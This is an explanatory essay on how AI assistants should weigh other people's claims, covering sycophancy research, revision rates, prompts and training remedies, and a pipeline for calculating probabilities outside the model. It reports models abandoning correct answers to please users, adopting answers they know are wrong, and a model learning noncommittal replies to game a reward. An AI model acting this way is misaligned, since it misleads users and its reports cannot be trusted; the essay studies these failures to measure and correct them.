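An assistant is also rarely anyone's equal. It may be better than the friends at arithmetic but know nothing about what their landlord promised in March. Elga extends the equal weight view to advisers who are better or worse than oneself, and allows that an adviser may be better on one subject and worse on another.

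Suppose the assistant gets 98% of sums like the cost of the train tickets right, and Ben gets 90% right. Their totals differ, and one is correct. If they err independently, the odds that the assistant is right are (0.98 × 0.10)/(0.02 × 0.90) = 5.4 to 1, or 84%. On the museum's hours, the assistant might be right 60% of the time from general knowledge, against 90% for Dan. The odds that the assistant is right are then 1 to 6, or 14%. It should therefore keep its total for the tickets and accept Dan's answer about the hours. The log-odds weights give the same answers.

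The total evidence view would also have the assistant recheck the ticket prices. Its 98% is an average over easy and hard sums. If this sum has three lines and the assistant can check each one, Ben's disagreement should hardly lower its confidence. If the evidence is a badly worded sign, the assistant's own reading deserves less trust than usual. The assistant has no evidence about the landlord except what people report, and Kelly accepts that their opinions should then settle the matter.

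On a steadfast view, the assistant may keep any total it worked out correctly. That doesn't help it decide what to do, because an assistant that had made a mistake would also think its total was correct. But a benchmark that penalises every change from a right answer comes close to enforcing this view, since it relies on an answer key that the model doesn't have. A developer would do better to measure the model's reliability on each kind of question, and have it recheck any shared evidence before deciding whether to change its answer.

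### Sycophancy as updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that models agree with mistaken users largely as a by-product of a useful behavior, revising their answers when the prompt contains new information. When models do this, they give too much weight to a user's unsupported assertion.

They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on exam questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. To each question, they added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. In different versions, they presented this claim as the user's belief or attributed it to an acquaintance of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

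The models gave up correct answers to agree with each of these sources. They followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user, and the user more often than the acquaintance. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer sided more often with whichever of the two seemed more trustworthy.

Models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, which is the right direction. If a question has ten options and a source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the source's answer multiplies the odds of that option over any other by 2.25, 9 or 81 at these three levels. Following a source that is right 90% of the time can therefore be justified even when it happens to be wrong. The researchers didn't calculate how far each model should have moved, so their results don't show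 how much of the movement was excessive.

They then added questions that the models had answered wrongly and suggested the right answer to each, so that half of all the suggestions were right. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would score far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most suggestions from experts and textbooks.

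Opus 5 may have been more confident in its answers, in which case changing them less was justified. But the same link appeared within single models. When the researchers used prompts or other methods to make a model follow the user less, it usually followed credible sources less too, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two drops.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism by searching two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for parameters that supported sycophantic answers. They set 1,000 of these parameters, out of billions, to zero. On new questions, Llama then changed 37.5% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 57.4%, and its scores on unrelated tasks stayed close to the original.

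The change also weakened useful corrections. When Llama had started with a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, the source raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 before the change but only 2.86 after it. Repeating the search using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source picked out 30% of the same weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama, compared with about 1% for a search based on recalling facts.

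### Sycophancy as approval seeking

The more common explanation is that models seek the user's approval because they were trained on people's ratings. The two explanations predict different results when researchers change who makes a claim, who sees the answer, or whether the user states a belief or only a wish.

| Change to the prompt | Prediction if the model is updating | Prediction if it seeks approval | Result |
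|---|---|---|---|
| The claim comes from someone other than the user | It still moves | It moves much less | It moved more for credible sources and less for an acquaintance |
| The user can't see the answer | No difference | It moves less | Little difference |
| The user states a wish instead of a belief | It hardly moves | It still moves | Two small models moved at least as often |

For the second test, Shapira and colleagues told the four frontier models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. They checked that the models understood the difference. One check offered a choice that earned points only if the user received the response. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect in both versions.

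This counts against the idea that a model works out whom it needs to please. It is weaker evidence against a trained habit of agreeing, because such a habit could persist when nobody is watching. Both versions also stated that only correctness would affect the score, which may have weakened any tendency to seek approval.

The third test supports the approval account. After messages such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option, Llama changed 57.7% of its answers, about the same as after ordinary statements of belief or doubt. Qwen changed 73.6% after these messages and 51.3% after ordinary statements. A wish is not evidence about a science question. But the models may have read the wish as an instruction, or reacted to the mention of an option, as small models do even when the wrong answer isn't attributed to anyone.

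Both accounts can be partly right, since training on people's ratings could be what makes a model give users' claims too much weight when it updates. Researchers could test this further by giving the same frontier models a belief or a wish about the answer, from either the user or a stranger, and either showing the model's answer to the user or hiding it. If only the user's wishes changed the answers, and only when the user could see them, the models would be seeking approval. If a stranger's wishes changed the answers just as much, pleasing the user couldn't be the explanation.

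### Harmful and beneficial revision

A test can measure the share of initially right answers that become wrong (the harmful revision rate) and the share of initially wrong answers that become right (the beneficial revision rate). Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both rates in four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then answered again after seeing answers from six scripted peers. The peers' answers were all wrong, all right or a mix of the two.

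| Model | Harmful, mixed peers | Harmful, all wrong | Beneficial, mixed peers | Beneficial, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Gemma would score best on a test that counted only harmful revision, but it accepted just one correction in twenty. Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong.

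Compared with mixed peers, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised the rate of beneficial revision by 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The baseline accounts for part of this gap. In the mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the group already favored the right answer, which left less room for beneficial revision to increase. With unanimous peers, the rates were 62.9% for harmful revision and 51.5% for beneficial revision.

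The remaining difference could arise even if models don't prefer errors. Any change from a right answer is harmful, but a change from a wrong answer helps only if the model picks the one right option. The questions a model gets wrong at first are also likely to be harder, and the peers gave no reasons that could have helped it solve them.

When the researchers asked the models to reconsider before finishing, harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 41.2% in cases where the peers all agreed on a wrong answer. Beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, in cases where the peers all agreed on the right answer. The models mostly went back to their first answers.

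### Models that discount their own answers

A model can defer too much even if it judges the speaker's reliability correctly, because it may give its own view too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, looked for this in twelve models, with more than ten million trials on subjects from arithmetic to genetics. They measured how probable a model found each answer before it saw a suggestion, and again afterwards. With two possible answers, their formula is

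new log-odds = w × old log-odds + effect of the suggestion.

Bayes' theorem requires w = 1. On arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models they tested.

Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer (odds of 19 to 1), and a source that is right 90% of the time gives the other answer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds fall to 19/9, so the model should keep its answer with 68% confidence. But if the model first underweights its own judgment by raising its odds to the power w, with w = 0.4, those odds shrink to 19^0.4, or about 3.2, before it considers the source's answer. The final odds are then 3.2/9, so the model switches to the source's answer with 73% confidence.

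If this happens with every message, each new claim also reduces the effect of earlier ones. Kawada and Kellis found order effects of the kind this predicts, which may help explain why the last speaker often has an advantage.

Some models even adopted answers that they could tell were wrong. The researchers asked them in a separate trial whether a suggested answer was valid. On logic problems, models that correctly rejected a suggestion in that trial still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Developers can detect deference the same way, by seeing whether a model rejects Dan's total when asked to check it but repeats it when Dan is in the chat.

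Whether a suggestion helps also depends on how accurate the model is without it. Kawada and Kellis derive a threshold much like the one Feng and colleagues used to decide when a model should consult its advisers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone, 95% after a right suggestion and 30% after a wrong one. Suggestions improve its accuracy on average only if they are right more than 62% of the time. For a stronger model, with corresponding figures of 90%, 98% and 40%, they must be right more than 86% of the time. A friend who is right 75% of the time would therefore help the first model and harm the second. One assistant's accuracy also varies by subject, so the same friend could help it on one subject and harm it on another, and no rule that considers only the speaker can be best. If an assistant updated correctly, hearing another opinion would never lower its average accuracy.

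### Scoring two models

Suppose a developer tests two models on yes-or-no questions. Alone, each model gets 75% of questions of this kind right. After each answer, a speaker independently gives an opinion, and the prompt gives the speaker's accuracy, which is either 60% or 90%. The developer keeps 1,000 questions on which the speaker disagrees with the model, 600 with the 60% speaker and 400 with the 90% speaker.

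The model's own view has odds of 3 to 1 of being right. The weaker speaker's claim has odds of 1.5 to 1, so when the two conflict, the model should keep its answer, which will be right two times out of three. The stronger speaker's claim has odds of 9 to 1, so the model should switch, because its first answer will be right only one time in four. Of the 1,000 first answers, 500 are therefore right, 400 in conflicts with the weaker speaker and 100 in conflicts with the stronger one.

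Model A switches for 90% of the stronger speaker's claims and 2.5% of the weaker speaker's. Model B switches 20% of the time, whoever is speaking.

| | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Final accuracy | Same choice as Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Model A | 20% | 55% | 67.5% | 94.5% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% | 50% | 56% |
| Bayesian answer | 20% | 60% | 70% | 100% |

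A and B have the same harmful revision rate, and a model that never changes its answer scores better than both on that measure. But A makes nearly all the revisions it should, while B's final answers are no more accurate than its first ones. Even Bayesian updating has a harmful revision rate of 20%, because the stronger speaker is sometimes wrong and the model has no information that identifies those cases.

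The developer should compare probabilities as well as final answers. After the weaker speaker disagrees, a model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 75% to 67%. If it still reports 75%, it has ignored the speaker, and none of the scores in the table would reveal that.

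## Correcting bad weighting with instructions, training and separate calculation

Suppose an assistant behaves like Model B, which changes its answer 20% of the time no matter who is speaking. Its developer can give it different instructions, train it further, or weigh the claims in separate software and have the model write only the reply.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it costs | How it usually fails |
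|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A general lean toward or away from other people's answers | A few lines of prompt, sometimes longer answers | The model rejects good claims along with bad ones |
| Training | Habits that survive a change of prompt | Hundreds or thousands of examples, and access to the model | The model learns a shortcut that earns the reward |
| Separate calculation | Double counting, order effects and arithmetic | Extra processing, and someone has to supply the weights | A wrong merge or weight produces a precise wrong answer |

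### What instructions can change

Most published instructions against conformity tell a model to think for itself. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the downside of this approach. They gave 23 open models exam questions from MMLU and two harder sets, then told each model that several others agreed on a different answer. They recorded how many right answers a model kept when the group was wrong, and how many wrong answers it corrected when the group was right. The table shows how four instructions changed these rates on MMLU, in percentage points.

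| Instruction | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect on the answer before committing to it | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Act as a confident, independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Decide on the merits, and change only for a reason you can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Work through the question step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first three instructions made models more stubborn, as did two others that also demanded an immediate answer. The instruction with the best tradeoff among the five gained 5.1 points and lost 5.8. Hussain and Nielbo meant the instruction about nameable reasons to favour neither side, but it also made models more stubborn. The right and wrong groups sounded alike, so nothing in the prompt could help a model tell them apart.

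Whether the instruction to reflect helps overall depends on how often the group is right. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right alone and the group's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The instruction then saves 0.75 × 7.9 = 5.9 points when the group is wrong and loses 0.25 × 15.3 = 3.8 points when the group is right. It therefore helps only if unanimous groups are right less than about 61% of the time, and three friends who all checked the opening hours should be right more often than that.

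Step-by-step reasoning was the only method that raised both rates, though neither increase was statistically significant across MMLU as a whole. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, the model kept 7.2 points more of its right answers and corrected 9.6 points more of its wrong ones. In subjects that mainly require recall, neither rate changed significantly. An instruction to reason step by step should therefore help an assistant with the total price of the train tickets, but not with the museum's opening hours.

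Hussain and Nielbo also recommend having a model work out its answer before it sees other answers, if the question allows it. This doesn't protect the model by itself. The small models that Qu and colleagues tested had all answered alone first but still abandoned most of their right answers when six peers disagreed. The early answer is useful mainly to the developer, who can compare it with the final one or use it as a prior.

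An instruction to list the evidence before the names has a similar purpose. Qu and colleagues found that labelling a peer as an authority drew models toward that peer's answer whether it was right or wrong. A developer could replace the names with numbers while the model lists everyone's evidence, then restore the names for the reply. This can only work if people have given evidence. If Ana and Dan just write "closed" and "open", the list will be empty.

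Telling a model to ignore repetition can make it throw away good evidence, as the instruction to count each source once did with strong models. Models may also discount insistence already, so a warning about insistent speakers could make a model discount them twice. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests on MMLU, a group that stated its wrong answer with great certainty overturned 18.6% of right answers, compared with 22.8% for a group that stated it plainly.

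### Instructions and training on KAIROS

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) compared instructions with two kinds of training. Their benchmark, KAIROS, simulates a quiz in which the model plays alongside three to six other agents. The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each question and its confidence, then scripted the other agents around that answer. An agent could repeat the model's answer or give the most plausible wrong alternative. It could also disagree more helpfully, by giving the right answer if the model was wrong and the least plausible option if the model was right.

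The prompt also showed four earlier rounds, in which the agents had agreed with the model anywhere from never to always. This history measured rapport more than reliability, because agents earned trust by agreeing with the model even when the model was wrong. It still affected the model's answers. When agents backed the most plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it, but only 54% if they always had.

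For supervised fine-tuning, Song and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers to prompts that included the other agents. For reinforcement learning, each model wrote several answers to a prompt, and training favoured the highest-scoring ones. The next table gives accuracy without and with the other agents, averaged over four kinds of task. The reinforcement learning column shows the most accurate setup, which rewarded correct answers and included the other agents during training.

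| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50%, then 45% | 46%, then 40% | 57%, then 52% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49%, then 50% | 51%, then 49% | 61%, then 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60%, then 53% | 58%, then 45% | 70%, then 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62%, then 55% | 50%, then 43% | 64%, then 58% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 65%, then 59% | 66%, then 50% | 76%, then 71% |

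Supervised fine-tuning made every model less accurate when answering in the group. The models accepted more corrections but abandoned many more of their right answers. When Llama 3.2 3B had got a question wrong and agents offered the right answer, it accepted the correction 44% of the time before training and 94.5% afterwards. The models may have learned to follow whoever disagreed with them, since that was the right thing to do in some of the training prompts.

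Reinforcement learning raised every model's accuracy by 4 to 12 points when it answered in a group with other agents. But the models also became more accurate when answering alone, and they still scored 3 to 6 points lower in the group than alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering questions better, and little came from weighing the other agents' answers better.

Telling models to be confident and critical left their average accuracy in the group almost unchanged, at 52.4%, though it helped some of them when they worked alone. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5 7B's score rose from 31% to 67% when it worked alone, but only from 39% to 44% in the group.

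These first experiments tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest lost the least accuracy in the group. A later version of the study, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, concludes instead that larger models resist social influence better and benefit from instructions, while smaller ones need carefully configured reinforcement learning. The instruction to be confident increased the average relative loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 11.3% in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but eliminated a 3.6% loss in larger ones. A prompt that helps a large model could therefore make a small one less accurate.

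### Rewarding resistance and updating together

Training a model only to resist pressure can also make it resist good evidence. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, wrote questions on which a user's disagreement was either evidence or mere pressure, depending on how reliable the prompt said the user was. After training on resistance alone, a model resisted forms of pressure it hadn't seen before, but it updated on good evidence only about 1% of the time. Training explicitly for both resistance and updating achieved both. The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), but the result fits the link between sycophancy and useful updating that Shapira and colleagues found in larger ones.

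Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, built both goals into a five-part reward. For each question, they wrote two passages with opposing evidence. A user then asserted one side, with varying degrees of authority. The reward compared the model's answer with the one it had given after reading the same passage without pressure. The model got a higher reward for following the passage when it contradicted the user, and for agreeing with the user when the passage supported them. Ignoring both the user and the passage therefore didn't increase the reward.

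The training reduced sycophancy in all five models tested. On a separate benchmark with kinds of pressure absent from the training, one measure of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points. In an early run, a model learned to write short, noncommittal answers, which wouldn't help a group decide whether to buy tickets. The researchers fixed this by first training the model on answers written without pressure, then penalising it more strongly for drifting away from them.

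The method uses the answer the model gives without pressure as the standard, so on many questions it can't correct a mistake in that answer. It also involves one user at a time and doesn't teach a model which of several people to trust.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem in *Epistemic Context Learning*. They showed small models two peers' answers to five earlier questions and a new one. One peer had been right on all the earlier questions and the other had been wrong on all of them. Models trained only to answer correctly made little use of this record and relied heavily on the peers' current answers. When both peers were wrong on the new question, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy on maths problems fell from 73% to 5%.

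The researchers then split the task into two steps. The model first read only the history and named the more reliable peer, then read the new question and the peers' answers. When they rewarded the model for naming the right peer as well as for answering correctly, its accuracy rose from 73% to 81%. When they used the same rewards without separating the steps, accuracy dropped to 62%, because the model used clues in the current answers to pick out the reliable peer and neglected the history.

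Large models did better with the two steps, even without further training. In a test of only 40 questions, where one peer was right and three gave deceptive answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, compared with 90% when it answered alone. But a trusted peer can also mislead the model. When the researchers made the reliable peer wrong and the others right, Gemini 3 Flash's performance fell by more than 40%.

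### Calculating the answer outside the model

Zhou and colleagues separated judging the speakers from judging their claims, but left both jobs to a model. A developer can also have ordinary code do the weighing:

1. The model answers the question without seeing the chat, which supplies the prior.
2. The model reads the chat and fills in a table of speakers, claims, sources and reasons.
3. The software merges claims that come from the same source.
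4. It assigns each remaining source a reliability, from past records or from a fixed list for each kind of evidence.
5. It calculates the probability of each answer.
6. The model writes the reply from the table and the result.

Suppose the museum chat contains five messages. Ana writes that the city website lists the museum as closed on Mondays. Ben has just looked at the same page and agrees. Carla phoned the museum on Friday, and someone told her it would be closed. Dan says it is open because he walked through it last Monday, then posts again that it is definitely open. The model extracts this table:

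| Message | Speaker | Claim | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Closed | City website | The page lists the opening days |
| 2 | Ben | Closed | City website | He has just looked at it |
| 3 | Carla | Closed | Phone call | Someone at the museum said so |
| 4 | Dan | Open | His own visit | He was there last Monday |
| 5 | Dan | Open | His own visit | None |

The software merges messages 1 and 2, and messages 4 and 5, which leaves three sources. If its list gives a website a reliability of 0.6, a phone call 0.8 and a personal visit 0.9, the visit multiplies the odds for "open" by 9, the call divides them by 4, and the website divides them by 1.5. With an even prior, the odds are 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, so the museum has a 60% chance of being open.

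A single mistake can change both the answer and the advice, since the friends should go only if that probability is above 75%.

| Mistake | Probability of "open" |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Counting Ben's look at the website as a separate source | 50% |
| Counting Dan's second message as new evidence | 93% |
| Merging Carla's phone call with the website | 86% |
| Giving Dan's visit a reliability of 0.8 | 40% |

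The wrong merge would lead the friends to buy tickets. This mistake is easy to make if Carla writes only "the museum says it's closed", which could refer to a call or a web page. The error in Dan's reliability is only 0.1, but it makes "closed" the more likely answer.

Software can quickly repeat the calculation with each doubtful merge undone and each weight slightly changed. If the advice changes, the assistant should ask about whatever caused the change before it recommends anything. Here it could ask Carla whether the person on the phone had checked this particular Monday. The software should also check that the model's reply gives the calculated probability, because the model could still write "definitely open".

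The strongest models can already do these calculations, so for them the main advantage of the pipeline is that people can inspect and correct the table. The model still has to work out from a few casual messages who relied on what.

### Two parts of the pipeline in experiments

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models benefit from a separate estimate of each speaker's reliability. Six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters discussed a user's claim over several rounds. The researchers had first measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer after giving a different answer on its own, and they told every model how its peers ranked, from least to most sycophantic.

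With the simplest version of these rankings, the majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often at the end of the discussion. The smallest Llama model improved by 22 points. The method needs only a few lines of prompt. The researchers saw a similar improvement on 15 other subjects without measuring the rankings again.

But the user was wrong every time, so a model that always contradicted the user would have looked like the best adviser. The experiment would be more convincing if the user had been right half the time.

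Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, tested what happens when software removes repeated claims. Agents tried to schedule a meeting through shared message boards while hostile agents repeatedly posted that one participant was travelling all week. The software measured how far support for the false answer fell when it removed each message, and how much support each message provided alone. It then searched for a small set of messages whose removal would make that support collapse.

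In 220 cases, an agent had already accepted the false claim. The table shows what those agents answered when asked again.

| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The one whose removal reduced support the most | 50% |
| The same number as the method chose, at random | 41% |
| The set chosen by the method | 2% |

Correct answers rose from 18% to 80%. Removing a single message did little because the remaining copies were enough to support the false answer. A developer who tests messages by deleting them one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them matters.

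This method finds the messages that support an answer, whether or not the answer is right. In recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to vote out secret impostors, the same kind of removal cut repeated votes against a real impostor from 92% to 54%. A separate check therefore has to establish that a claim is false before software deletes it.

For a group chat, merging copies is safer than deleting them all, because the source they repeat is still evidence. If the software deleted both messages about the city website, it would lose that evidence, and the probability that the museum is open would rise from 60% to 69%.

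### An acceptance checklist

Someone who has to approve an assistant for group chats should ask the developer for these results, from the finished product and on the kinds of questions its users will ask:

- The model's answers without the chat, as a baseline for every other test.
- Both its harmful and its beneficial revision rates.
- How often the answer changes when the developer swaps names, reorders independent messages or repeats a claim. It should change no more often than when the same chat runs twice.
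- The probabilities it gives when three people quote one page and when three people checked separately. Separate checks should move it further.
- Its answers when every speaker is wrong, and when a speaker with an excellent record is wrong.
- A test in which a manager is wrong about a fact but has the right to give the instruction.
- For a product with a separate calculation, a hand check of the tables from 100 real chats, including how many wrong merges changed the advice.
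- Twenty complete replies to read. Each should report the claims accurately, give the evidence behind the answer and say how sure the assistant is.
- A commitment to repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the message format changes.
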